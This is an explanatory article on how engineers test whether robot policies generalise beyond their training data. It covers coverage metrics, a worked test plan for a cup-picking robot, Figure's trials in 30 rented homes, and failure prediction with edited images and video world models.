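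The two home episodes would have been easy to miss. Both labels spell "airfryer" as one word, so a literal search for "air fryer" would not return them. Neither label contains the word "close", and the second reads as if the robot had set the basket down on the counter. Labels also contain typos, such as "teh fridge" in one of the π0.7 paper's examples. The paper's account of the air-fryer task mentions similar appliances in human data and external datasets but not the two robot episodes, so even the people who built the corpus gave two slightly different descriptions of what it held.

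### Was the task seen or unseen?

Ai and colleagues write that they can't definitively determine which tasks are truly "seen" or "unseen" because their dataset is so large and diverse. A related skill may be in the data under a different label. Pulling out a drawer by its handle, for instance, takes much the same movement as pulling out a fryer basket, but a search for "fryer" won't find the drawer demonstrations. The skill may also have been recorded during another task. If an operator pushed an air fryer aside while wiping a counter, the label would probably mention only the wiping.

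Web pretraining makes the question even harder. π0.7 started from Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, which has not published the model's training data. Physical Intelligence therefore can't search all the data that shaped its robot policy. Web pages contain no joint commands for a robot arm, but a model can learn from them what an air fryer looks like and that its basket slides out.

Ai and colleagues argue that it matters little in practice whether the behaviour is new or a remix of familiar parts, because either way the user gets a robot that can do the task without new data. That is a fair answer for someone who owns the air fryer in the experiment, but a tester needs to use the result to predict how the robot will handle other appliances. If success depended on a few training episodes with a sliding basket, the robot might do badly with a fryer whose lid lifts up.

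Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90% for seen tasks, and between 60% and 80% for unseen tasks and unseen pairings of task and robot. If some of the "unseen" tasks closely resembled tasks in the training data, success may be lower on tasks that don't.

Careful records can help engineers tell what the training data cover. The π0.7 team kept the robot's own attempts at the generalisation tests out of the training data so that the model would not be trained on the tests. It also built a test by reversing a known routine. The data included episodes of moving food from the fridge to the microwave, but the team had collected none of moving it from the microwave to the fridge. It is easier to check that one specific movement is missing than that a whole task is new, although an operator might still have put something back in the fridge during an episode.

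The search is much harder for someone outside the company, because developers often don't publish their training data. The π0.7 paper lists its training data only by broad type. An outsider can search DROID for air fryers, but finding the two home episodes required access to the company's recordings.

An outside tester can ask the developer to run the search and share the closest episodes. If that isn't possible, the tester can train the robot on new demonstrations of the base task, as Gao and colleagues did in the toy kitchen, so that at least the base task is familiar. The tester still won't know whether the unpublished data also include a changed version of the task.

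### Measuring the variety of movements

Two demonstrations with identical labels can contain different movements, so engineers also measure the recorded motion. The simplest measure is a map of where the gripper went. For example, an engineer divides a 40 cm square of table into 64 5 cm square cells and marks every cell the gripper passed over. If it passed over 48 of them, the map coverage is 75%.

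A map doesn't show how evenly the demonstrations are spread. Entropy does. If pᵢ is the share of demonstrations that start at position i, the entropy is

H = −sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ over all positions,

and e to the power H gives an effective number of positions. With 50 demonstrations spread evenly over five marker positions, that number is 5. With 30 at one position and 5 at each of the others, it falls to 3.4, although the map looks the same.

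Sirigiri and colleagues extended entropy to whole demonstrations. Their metric doesn't require training or running the policy. A pretrained vision network turns each camera image into an embedding. Each demonstration's embeddings, together with the robot's states and actions, form a path through a space with many dimensions. A mathematical summary called the signature describes the path's shape, from coarse to fine detail. A program compares the signatures to give each pair of demonstrations a similarity score, which is 1 for identical paths. The scores of n demonstrations fill an n-by-n table. The program divides each score by n, computes the table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1, and puts them into the entropy formula in place of the shares pᵢ.

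If all the demonstrations are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the entropy is 0. If every pair has a similarity of 0, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the effective number of demonstrations is n. Two demonstrations with a similarity of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and together count as about 1.4 demonstrations. The signature does not depend on how fast the robot moves along a path, so a slow lift and a quick lift look alike unless speed is one of the recorded quantities.

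A dataset can also show a robot in many states without showing how to get from one to another. Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies*, describe such data as disconnected islands and propose a measure called connected behavioral coverage. The measure treats the dataset as a graph in which each point is a state, such as "cracker box in the large tray", and each arrow is a demonstrated change from one state to another. The score is the number of different arrows in a given number of recorded hours.

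In one simulated packing task, a cracker box can be on the table or in one of three trays, which makes four states and 12 possible transitions between them. Ordinary demonstrations contained three of these transitions, while a second dataset, β-Data, contained seven. Both datasets would get the same score if engineers counted only the states visited.

β-Data has extra arrows because of how Kshitiz and colleagues collected it. One person operates the robot while a second person interferes, for example by taking an item out of the tray and putting it back on the table. The operator has to carry on from there without restarting. In simulation, a program interferes instead. For packing on a real robot, β-Data had 125 arrows, while the same number of hours of ordinary demonstrations had 72. When Kshitiz and colleagues counted only the 82 states found in both datasets, β-Data had 121 arrows and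 the ordinary demonstrations still had 72.

The measure counts each arrow once, no matter how the robot made the movement. In one trial, a jar lay on its side. A policy trained on ordinary demonstrations repeatedly tried and failed to grasp it below the lid, while a policy trained on β-Data dropped it once, then grasped it across the body and packed it. Demonstrations of either grasp would add the same arrow, from the table to the box. A dropped jar that lands back on the table adds no arrow, because the episode segment starts and ends in the same state. The score therefore doesn't reflect some of the recovery behaviour that β-Data was meant to provide.

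### Does a high coverage score predict success?

According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Lanus and colleagues found that a dataset with greater coverage leads to a better-performing model. The robot experiments only partly support this finding.

Sirigiri and colleagues trained policies on subsets of demonstrations from three simulated tasks and found correlations of 0.74 to 1.00 between a subset's entropy and the policy's success rate. But the subsets differed in size. A larger subset usually has more entropy and gives the policy more examples, so these correlations can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

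A fairer comparison keeps the number of demonstrations fixed and chooses them either for variety or at random. On the easiest task, picking up a can, the varied subsets did better throughout. On a harder task, fitting a square nut onto a peg, varied and random subsets did almost equally well with few demonstrations, and the varied ones had a small advantage with more. On the hardest task, which used two arms, small varied subsets did no better than random ones and sometimes slightly worse. Sirigiri and colleagues suggest that hard tasks need several similar demonstrations of each movement, which a small, varied set doesn't provide. On a real arm, a varied subset beat the full dataset in three of four tasks.

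β-Data raised success in all of Kshitiz and colleagues' task groups. Over 20 simulated packing tasks, the success rate was 69.7%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary demonstrations. On the real packing task it was 12 out of 20, compared with 4. The number of arrows is a poor guide to the size of the gain, however. For taking apart LEGO models, β-Data had only 19 arrows to the ordinary 15, yet success on one type of model rose from 5 trials in 20 to 19. On another type it rose from 2 to 6. With the smallest amount of training data, the order was reversed, and ordinary demonstrations did better on unfamiliar simulated tasks, at 16.5% to 6.0%.

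The policy also needed a record of its own recent actions to make full use of the data. Without that record, success on long simulated tasks with new goals and arrangements was 41.6% instead of 57.6%. Apart from its arrows, β-Data also differs from ordinary demonstrations in having many interruptions and retries. The results are therefore better evidence for this way of collecting data than for the score.

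An experiment with π0.7 separates the effects of variety and quantity more cleanly. Ai and colleagues trained one version without the 20% of their data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both had the same amount of data, but the first did substantially worse on short tasks for which the team had collected no demonstrations. This is good evidence that variety helps cause success on new tasks, but it doesn't give testers a score they could check in advance. Ai and colleagues also warn that very large datasets are hard to divide cleanly by diversity.

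Two datasets can cover the same tasks yet train policies that generalise differently. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) had people operate a robot to insert pegs of various shapes into matching holes. Some operators saw a camera image with the hole's shape masked, so they had to explore to find the fit. The policy was trained on unmasked images in both cases, but it did significantly better on unseen shapes when it learned from the "blindfolded" operators.

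Zisselman and colleagues also proved a bound on the policy's shortfall in which one term grows with the square root of I/m, where m is the number of demonstrated tasks and I is how much information about the task the demonstrator uses. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The proof assumes a finite set of actions, which a robot arm doesn't have, but the results of the peg experiment are consistent with the bound. Engineers could not detect this difference by counting the tasks in the corpus.

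The most detailed test of combinatorial coverage used handwritten digits instead of robots. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, the image's average brightness, and the image's region on a map made from embeddings. They then counted pairs of values of these factors.

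| Rotation | Accuracy | Test pairs missing from training | Training pairs missing from test | Accuracy if all the image's pairs were in training | Accuracy if any pair was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% | 21% | 9% |

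An engineer preparing a deployment would look at the share of test pairs missing from training. That share stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the test, rises steadily as accuracy falls. Its correlation with accuracy, calculated from the table, is −0.88, compared with −0.44 for the first measure. Each correlation is based on only six points.

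Cody and colleagues also found no correlation when they left out the embedding map, because the other three factors hardly change when a digit is rotated. Similarly, if a robotics team never listed table height as a factor, its coverage score would stay the same however high the customer's table was.

The coverage count was more useful for picking out difficult test cases. At every rotation, the network did worse on images with a pair missing from its training data. At 45°, it recognised 18% of these images and 49% of the others. But at 90°, it recognised only 21% of the images whose pairs had all appeared in training.

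## How is a test at the edge of the training data designed?

In the digit experiment, the coverage count was most useful for finding images that the network was likely to get wrong. Robot testers can use training records the same way, to decide where to look for failures, and then run trials to see whether the failures happen.

In this invented example, a robot arm picks up a plastic cup from a table and puts it on a tray fixed to the robot's base. The policy takes one image at a time, from a camera either in front of the table or at its side. The team recorded 20 demonstrations in each of 11 set-ups, 220 in all. Each cell in the data table lists the cameras the team used for one combination of table height and cup position.

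| Table height | Cup 20 cm left | Cup in the centre | Cup 20 cm right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 cm | Front, side | Front | Front |
| 75 cm | Front, side | Front | Front |
| 90 cm | Front, side | Front | No demonstrations |

### Starting from a base task

The tester first picks a base task well inside the training data and measures how often the robot succeeds at it. Here that could be a 75 cm table with the cup in the centre and the front camera. If the robot succeeds in 19 of 20 base trials and then in 8 of 20 on a higher table, the added height probably caused the drop. If it succeeds in only 9 of 20 base trials, the tester learns almost nothing about height from the 8 of 20.

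Repeating a few base trials during the day and again at the end can reveal unplanned changes in the setup. Someone may knock the camera, a gripper pad may wear smooth, or the daylight may fade. If the success rate on the base task drops from 19 of 20 in the morning to 5 of 10 in the afternoon, something other than the test conditions has changed, and the trials in between are suspect.

The base task can't show whether the changed task is physically possible for the arm, but an operator can check by doing the changed task by remote control. Ai and colleagues did this when they tested π0.7 on folding t-shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, for which they had no folding data. They recruited ten of their most experienced operators, none of whom had folded a shirt with those arms before. Each operator had three attempts and no practice, with the same starting arrangement, time limit and scoring as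 the policy. The operators succeeded in about 81% of trials and π0.7 in 80%. Many of π0.7's failures may therefore come from how awkward those arms are for folding, although the operators would probably have improved with practice.

### Listing what the deployment will vary

Next, the tester lists the factors that will vary at the site where the robot will work, and marks which values of each factor the demonstrations cover. The 22 axes from the toy-kitchen study are a good guide to which factors to consider, but the values have to come from the site.

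Suppose the cup robot is going to a canteen. The tables there are between 72 and 95 cm high, people leave cups up to 25 cm to either side of the centre, and the installer may choose either camera. The demonstrations cover heights of 70, 75 and 90 cm, so many of the canteen's tables could fall in the gap between 75 and 90 cm or above 90 cm. A 60 cm table is also outside the data, but the canteen has none, so that test can wait.

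The list should also include things that never changed during recording. If the team used the same white cup for all 220 demonstrations, cup colour has only one covered value. Such constants are easy to miss because people rarely log something that is always the same.

### Four ways to choose a test value

Sorting possible tests by how the new value relates to those covered by the training data helps with planning. The four groups here are not an industry standard, and some tests fit more than one.

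A value in a gap between covered values tests interpolation. For the cup robot, the obvious choice is a table of about 82 cm, roughly midway between 75 and 90 cm. Most engineers would expect the robot to pass. A failure would be serious because it would mean they can't trust the robot even between two heights they recorded.

To test extrapolation, the tester should choose a value just past the range, such as 95 cm. If the tester goes straight to 120 cm and the robot fails, the limit could be anywhere from 90 to 120 cm, and the canteen's highest table is right at the start of that interval.

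A new combination consists of values that each appear in the demonstrations, but never together. The cup robot's data include 90 cm tables and cups on the right, but never both at once. When the tester counts the demonstrations for each pair of values, such combinations have a count of zero.

The tester can also choose a case that contradicts a regularity in the data. The side camera filmed only cups on the left, so the policy may have learned either to find the cup in the image or to reach left whenever the image comes from the side. Both possibilities fit all 220 demonstrations equally well, but they lead to different movements if the tester keeps the side camera and puts the cup on the right.

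Such a case is always a new combination too, but here the tester can predict the mistake. A policy that relies on the camera view will reach 40 cm to the left of the cup. To find these regularities, the tester can go back to the pairwise counts and look for a value that occurs with only one value of another factor, as the side camera does with the left position.

### Six tests for the cup robot

The table of demonstrations is enough to derive six tests. Each of the first five either changes one thing about a familiar set-up or combines familiar values in a new way. The sixth, Test F, changes two things at once, both to values beyond the range of the data.

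| Test | Table height | Cup position | Camera | Reason for the choice | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 cm | Centre | Front | Gap between 75 and 90 cm | The policy does not interpolate between table heights |
| B | 95 cm | Centre | Front | Just past the highest table | The height limit is between 90 and 95 cm |
| C | 75 cm | 25 cm right | Front | Just past the rightmost position | The position limit is between 20 and 25 cm |
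| D | 90 cm | 20 cm right | Front | New combination | Handling each value separately is not enough to handle both |
| E | 75 cm | 20 cm right | Side | Contradicts the link between the side camera and the left | The policy infers the cup's position from the camera view |
| F | 95 cm | 25 cm right | Front | Two changes at once | If the robot passed B and C, the changes are harder together |

The last column applies only if the robot succeeds in the nearest conditions that the training data covers. Before test A, the tester should run the robot at 90 cm with the cup in the centre. If it fails there, it has trouble with a height in its training data, and the gap in the data does not explain the failure.

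Test E needs two such checks, one with the side camera and the cup on the left, the other with the front camera and the cup on the right. If the robot passes both but then reaches left in test E and closes the gripper on air, it is probably relying on the camera view to decide where to reach. If it instead reaches towards the cup and misses by 2 cm, it has found the cup but aims less accurately from that angle. Both are failures, so the tester's notes need to describe the movement as well as the result.

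In tests D and F, the cup is high up and far to the right, where the arm may be close to the limit of its reach. An operator should first try to pick it up using the arm. If the operator can't do it either, the robot's failure isn't evidence about the training data.

A tester who is short of time might run test F first. If the robot passes, it can probably handle tests B and C too, so the tester can skip them. If it fails, the tester doesn't know whether the height, the position or both caused the failure, and has to test each change separately anyway. Starting with F therefore makes sense only when the tester expects the robot to pass.

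### Keeping everything else the same

Any difference between two conditions other than the one being tested could also explain the result. If the cup's handle faced the gripper on the 75 cm table and faced away on the 82 cm table, the handle's direction rather than the table height could explain the failures. The tester can mark the cup's position with tape to keep it the same. To vary the setup, the tester can write down five starting arrangements, with the handle at different angles, and use the same five at every height.

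The tester should also write down the scoring rule before the first trial. For the cup robot, a trial might count as a success if the robot has placed the cup upright on the tray and let go of it within 60 seconds. The rule should cover awkward cases, such as a robot that drops the cup on the table, picks it up again and finishes in time.

Without a stopping rule, a tester may stop one robot at the first odd movement and give another time to recover, which makes the second look better. The rule can set a time limit and a maximum contact force, specify which events require a person to step in, and count every stopped trial as a failure.

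When a test compares two policies, the scorer should not know which one is running. A program can draw the policy at random before each trial and keep the choice hidden until the end. The person who resets the table should not know either, because someone who expects the next policy to fail may put the cup in a slightly easier place without meaning to. Hiding the policy is harder if the two move in recognisably different ways, but somebody who did not watch the trial can then score it from a photograph of the tray.

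Finally, the policy itself has to stay fixed. If engineers look at the results, adjust the policy and run the same six tests again, the score may improve only because they have tuned the policy to those six tests.

### Moving outward until the robot fails

Test B gives a result at only one height. To find the limit, the tester starts at the edge of the training data and moves outward in small steps.

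The size of the steps depends on what happens if the policy ignores the change. Suppose the demonstrations use a 90 cm table and the gripper's fingertips stop 2 cm above it. A policy that repeats the same movement on a higher table will just touch the surface at 92 cm and press into it at 93 cm. With steps of 1 cm, the tester sees the clearance shrink before there is any hard contact. If the first step were 10 cm, the arm would try to push the gripper 8 cm into the table.

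Lowering the table is gentler, because the same mistake leaves the gripper too high. A tester who doesn't know whether the policy responds to height could start with a table slightly below 70 cm, even if the canteen has none that low. The result wouldn't give the upper limit, but it would show whether the arm adjusts.

The test should let the robot fail safely. The controller can limit the arm's speed and force and keep the gripper inside a set region. A person checks that the emergency stop works and stands by to use it. A plastic cup can replace a glass one, as long as the tester remembers that the two differ in weight and friction. Some failures are too dangerous to provoke, such as those involving a hot drink or people within reach. In those cases, the tester has to stop short of the robot's limit and report the last condition that was safe to try.

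The robot sometimes fails even on the base task, so a single failed trial does not establish its limit. The tester can run several trials at each step and decide beforehand how many failures will end the series. One more step after that is worth trying if it is safe, because a robot may fail at 94 cm when the table edge reflects a lamp into the camera, and succeed again at 96 cm.

The result should include the conditions that stayed fixed, for example "up to 93 cm, with the cup in the centre and the front camera", because the limit could be lower with the cup on the left. Some factors, such as the instruction, can't be varied in steps. There is nothing halfway between "put the cup on the tray" and "take the cup off the tray", so the tester has to choose cases one by one.

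### Instructions that go against the training data

Ai and colleagues first tested how well π0.7 follows instructions in 14 scenarios, each with three to six instructions in a row. The scenarios took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The team couldn't easily tell how new the instructions were, though, so it then wrote some that were deliberately unusual.

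The robot had to rearrange objects on an office desk. Some instructions used wording like that in the training data, such as "pick up the spoon" or "put the spoon to the left of the fork". Others described an object indirectly, such as whatever a person would eat soup with or the fruit on the biggest plate. π0.7 and its predecessors π0.5 and π0.6 all did well with the familiar wording, but π0.7 did significantly better than the older models with the indirect wording.

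The ordinary instructions serve as the base task. Since all three models could pick up and place objects on that desk, the older models' trouble with the unusual instructions is probably due to the language. The comparison is cleanest if both instructions refer to the same object. "Pick up the grapes" and "pick up the fruit on the largest plate" require the same movement if the grapes are on that plate, so only the wording differs.

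Two further tests contradicted habits in the training data. In that data, "bussing" a table always meant putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. A robot trained on this can do the job while ignoring the instruction, because the scene alone is enough to predict what comes next. In "Reverse Bussing", Ai and colleagues told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The other test, "Reverse Fridge to Microwave", was the reversed kitchen routine mentioned earlier, with a plate of frozen food.

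The older models struggled with both tests. π0.7 did much better, but on the fridge task it needed a second model, which generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues call these pictures critical for success on that task. One explanation is that the robot is less likely to repeat the old habit when given a picture of the plate inside the fridge than when given a written instruction. The fridge result therefore applies to the two models together, and π0.7 would probably do worse without the picture generator.

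Ai and colleagues report average progress through each task. Reverse Bussing has 12 objects, and the robot gets one point for each of the seven dishes or utensils it puts in the rubbish bin and each of the five pieces of rubbish it puts in the tub. A robot that puts everything in the bin scores 58% without telling dishes from rubbish, and one that puts everything in the tub scores 42%, so a score of about half is weak evidence that the robot understood the instruction. A robot scores 0 if it sorts the objects the usual way out of habit, but also if it doesn't move at all, so a tester should record where each object ended up.

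The fridge task has a similar problem. It gives one point each for opening the microwave, taking out the plate, closing the microwave, opening the fridge, putting the plate in, and closing the fridge. The four door movements are also part of the familiar version of the task, so a robot could score 4 out of 6 (67%) by opening and closing both doors without touching the plate. Only the two plate points require the robot to go against its habit, so they are worth reporting separately.

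### Thirty rented homes

A company may also want to know how often its robot would succeed in a typical new home, where many things change at once. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, tried to measure this in September 2026. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were "doing tasks without any new training". The robots used policies from the Helix 2.5 model and had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed.

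The robots had already learned these tasks elsewhere. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's write-up, Figure first trained a general model on Index, its dataset of human behaviour. It then trained a separate policy for each of the three tasks on data from other places. The homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, and the sofas, beds and surfaces for folding towels were whatever each home already had. "Without any new training" is therefore accurate for the 30 homes, but the robots didn't work out how to make a bed by themselves.

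Figure bought the test objects separately and used an AI model to search the task data for matches. People then reviewed the search results. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes. It used one fixed policy per task in all of them and did not use any test results to choose that policy.

The starting arrangements were deliberately messy. People scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels without controlling their folds, and rumpled the bedding. Trials received no partial credit, and if a person had to step in for safety, the trial ended and counted as a failure.

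For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies from random weights, with the same architecture and task data but without Index, and ran the same tests on them.

| Task | Needed for success | Time limit | Successes without Index | Successes with Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 1 minute per toy | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 3 minutes per towel | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
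| Making the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, duvet spread out | 1 minute per pillow and per side of the duvet | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives 9% for the policies without Index, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%. This difference hardly matters when the result with Index was 56%. Only the pretraining differed, so the gap is strong evidence that Index helped the robot in unfamiliar homes. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, the evaluation was also blind. Blinding probably helped less than usual, since anyone who watched a few trials could have guessed which policy was which.

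Counting only full completion as success makes sense for a customer who wants the whole room tidy, but it makes tasks with different numbers of objects hard to compare. If each toy has the same chance of ending up in the basket, independently of the others, a 40% success rate with 14 toys corresponds to about 94% per toy, because 0.937¹⁴ ≈ 0.40. For four towels, a 62% success rate corresponds to only about 89% per towel. On that assumption, the robot was more reliable with a single toy than with a single towel, although tidying had the lowest success rate of the three tasks. The same calculation gives about 81% per toy without Index, so an improvement from 81% to 94% per toy makes the success rate for the whole room eight times as high.

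爱范儿 also reports that no test task, such as making beds, made up more than 1.90% of the Index data. But even a small share of Index can amount to many hours of recordings. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reports in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) that Index now grows by about 35 minutes of recorded human experience every second, or about 50,400 hours a day. At that rate, 1.90% of one day's recordings would be about 960 hours. Figure also checked the test objects against the task data, but similar towels and toys may still appear in Index.

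A new home may still be close to the training data. If its bed is 55 cm high and the task data include beds of 50 and 60 cm, that bed tests interpolation. 极客公园's writer thought the homes in the video still looked like 30 well-lit show flats. If so, the test covered many layouts but perhaps little variation in lighting or clutter.

极客公园 also reports two criticisms from people in robotics. Tony Zhao, a co-founder of the rival company Sunday Robotics, pointed to the 183 failures and argued that useful work takes reliability as well as generalisation. That is a fair objection to leaving the robot alone in a home with children or glassware. Nikolai Ensslen, a co-founder of the motion-control company Synapticon, took the numbers as proof that imitation learning doesn't generalise.

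Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from the 56% alone. If the robot succeeds in 60% of trials in familiar homes, it is unreliable but generalises well, whereas if it succeeds in 95% of them, it generalises badly. To find out which is true, Figure would need to run the same policies in the homes where it collected the task data. The closest comparison that 爱范儿 reports is with an older model, Helix 02, which Figure had trained on data from the place where it was tested. In the 30 new homes, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much task data. This suggests that the tasks are hard even in a familiar place, but because the models differ, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new homes.

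极客公园 notes that the robot succeeded at least once in each of the 30 homes. This is unsurprising, because each home had 14 trials on average, and a robot with a 56% success rate would be very unlikely to fail every trial in any home. Each task had fewer than five trials per home, too few to identify the homes where the robot did badly.

The totals also can't show why the robot failed, because the furniture, objects, lighting and floor space all changed together. If Figure suspected that bed height caused the failures, it could go back to one home, keep the same bedding, and raise the same bed a few centimetres at a time.

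## Can failures be predicted before the robot is tested?

Testing how a robot handles one raised bed in one home takes the robot, a safety operator and many trials, and the result applies only to that bed. Some tests are also too dangerous to continue until the robot fails. Engineers therefore try to predict failures from images or in simulation, and save the real trials for the conditions most likely to make the robot fail.

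Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoboART, a method that predicts which changes would lower a policy's success rate the most and estimates the success rate under each change. It does this without running the robot in the changed conditions, using only the policy, the robot's success rate under nominal conditions and some images from ordinary episodes.

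### From an edited photo to a predicted success rate

The robot was a Kuka arm that picked up blocks, plush toys, small cans and artificial fruit from a pink mat. One camera was mounted overhead and another on the arm's wrist. Motion-planning software, rather than a human operator, produced the more than 3,000 demonstrations in the training data.

RoboART starts with images from the first moment of episodes held out from training. An image-editing model, Imagen 3, makes four versions of each image by following a written instruction, such as to add a black rubbish bin at the edge of the mat without covering any objects. A vision-language model compares the four with the original and picks the best one, or rejects them all if none shows the requested change.

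The edited image then goes into the policy's own network, which turns it into an embedding on the way to choosing an action. RoboART compares this embedding, a, with the embedding b of a training image:

distance = 1 − (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The image's anomaly score is its average distance to the k nearest training images, with k set to 5 or 10 in the main experiments.

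Engineers more often use scores like this to monitor robots during deployment. Taking the embedding from the policy rather than from a general vision network makes the score specific to that policy. If the policy has learned to ignore the colour of the mat, a blue mat will hardly change the embedding, so the score will stay low even though the picture looks very different to a person.

RoboART also needs a threshold above which an image counts as an anomaly. Suppose the robot succeeds in a share R of nominal trials, and there are n unedited images that the policy did not train on. RoboART sorts their scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1)R, rounded up. Then

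predicted success = 1 − (edited images above the threshold) ÷ (all edited images).

For example, let R be 65% and n be 19. Since (19 + 1) × 0.65 = 13, the threshold is the 13th smallest score, say 0.12. Suppose for simplicity that embeddings have two numbers and k is 1. An edited image of a higher table has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), and the nearest training image has (1, 0). Both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, which is above the threshold. If 85 of 100 edited images of the higher table have distances above the threshold, the predicted success rate is 15%. If 36 of 100 images with a person beside the table do, the prediction is 64%.

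This way of setting a threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method. It guarantees that a new nominal image has at most a 35% chance of exceeding the threshold. But the nominal images that exceed it need not be the ones on which the robot fails. Only real trials can test the hypothesis that the share of anomalies also follows the failure rate in changed conditions.

### Twelve conditions on a real robot

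Majumdar and colleagues ran more than 500 trials to find out. They tested two policies, each of which succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials. One was an ordinary diffusion policy. The other was a hybrid that moved the arm to a chosen point near the object and then switched to fine movements. Each policy had at least 20 trials in each of twelve other conditions: red, green or blue lighting; a red, green or blue background; a black bin, a white bin, a laptop or a candle as a distractor; a person close to the table; and a different table height.

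RoboART correctly predicted that changing the table's height would reduce the policy's success far more than having a person stand close to the table. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut success from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference. The effect of height was the biggest surprise, because the demonstrations contained objects all over the mat, which might have been expected to prepare the policy for a slightly higher or lower table.

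Across the twelve conditions, the rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for the hybrid policy and 0.7 for the diffusion policy. The predicted success rate was off by an average of 10 percentage points for the hybrid and 19 for the diffusion policy. With 20 real trials and 100 edited images per condition, chance alone would produce an average error of about 10 points at most. Chance could therefore explain roughly all of the hybrid's error, but not all of the diffusion policy's. Majumdar and colleagues describe the 19-point error as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which seems generous.

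With an error of 10 to 19 points, the method is accurate enough to distinguish a condition with 10% success from one with 65%, but not to determine whether a robot meets a 90% target. It also gets harder to use as policies improve. For a policy with 99% nominal success, the formula requires at least 99 held-out images, and with exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score among them.

The results also depend on settings that a tester would have to choose in advance. With other values of k and other numbers of training images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. The published predictions use settings that gave correlations near the top of those ranges, and a tester can't identify those settings without first running trials in changed conditions.

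### Unrealistic images and misleading scores

Some of the errors come from the editing. When Imagen 3 turned the light blue, it did not move the shadows as a real lamp would. It also edited the overhead and wrist images separately, so a new bin could have one shape from above and another from the wrist. To simulate a change in table height, Majumdar and colleagues used an instruction that changed only the colour of the mat, then zoomed in on the table. The predicted drop therefore can't be attributed to height alone, because the mat's colour changed as well as the table's apparent size.

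Better editing would not remove all the errors. Majumdar and colleagues also computed the anomaly scores from real photographs of the changed conditions, which have no editing faults. The average error was 20 points for the hybrid policy and 21 for the diffusion policy. These figures come from only about 20 photographs per condition, and for the diffusion policy the experimenters had to loosen the threshold because most of the images counted as anomalies under the original one. Still, the figures suggest that much of the error comes from treating unfamiliarity as failure, when a policy may be able to pick up a can in front of a background it has never seen.

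The opposite mistake, predicting success when the policy will fail, is more dangerous. It can happen because the policy's own embedding can leave out the details that the policy wrongly ignores. In test E for the cup robot, a policy that has learned to reach left whenever it gets the side view may almost ignore the cup, which is now on the right. Its embedding could then be very close to those of the training images, and the score would predict success even though the gripper would miss the cup.

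RoboART can't predict the effects of hidden factors, such as the weight of a milk carton. It also uses only the first image of an episode, so it can't detect drift that begins later.

### Collecting data where the policy is weak

Majumdar and colleagues then used the predictions to decide what to record next. They chose the three conditions with the lowest predictions for the hybrid policy: blue lighting, a changed table height and a blue background. They recorded about an hour of data (around 100 demonstrations) in each condition, then trained the policy further on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

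The success rate rose to between two and seven times its earlier level in the three conditions, and to between two and five times under the other colours of lighting and background, for which no new data had been recorded. Nominal performance also improved. Multiples like these can exaggerate a gain, because a success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts at 14% or less.

The experiment shows that the extra data helped, but not how much of the improvement came from using the predictions to choose that data. Measuring this would require training a second policy on the same amount of new data from three conditions picked at random. Training data collected under blue light also helped the robot under red and green light, so data from three random conditions might have helped a good deal too.

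### Running the policy inside a video model

A video model can, in principle, show what happens after the robot starts to move, which a single edited image can't. It predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's movements, and developers often call such a model a world model. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's video generator Veo 2 to an ALOHA 2 robot with four cameras.

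A simulated trial starts with one image from each camera and an instruction. The policy outputs about a second of movement. The video model receives the images and the planned positions of the arms, and generates what all four cameras would see. The policy receives these images in place of real ones and outputs its next movements. This loop continues for eight seconds. A person then watches the video and scores it as a success or a failure.

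An image editor first creates the condition to be tested by altering the overhead view, for example by adding a toy. A separate version of Veo then generates the other three views to match, which addresses the inconsistency between cameras that RoboART did not resolve.

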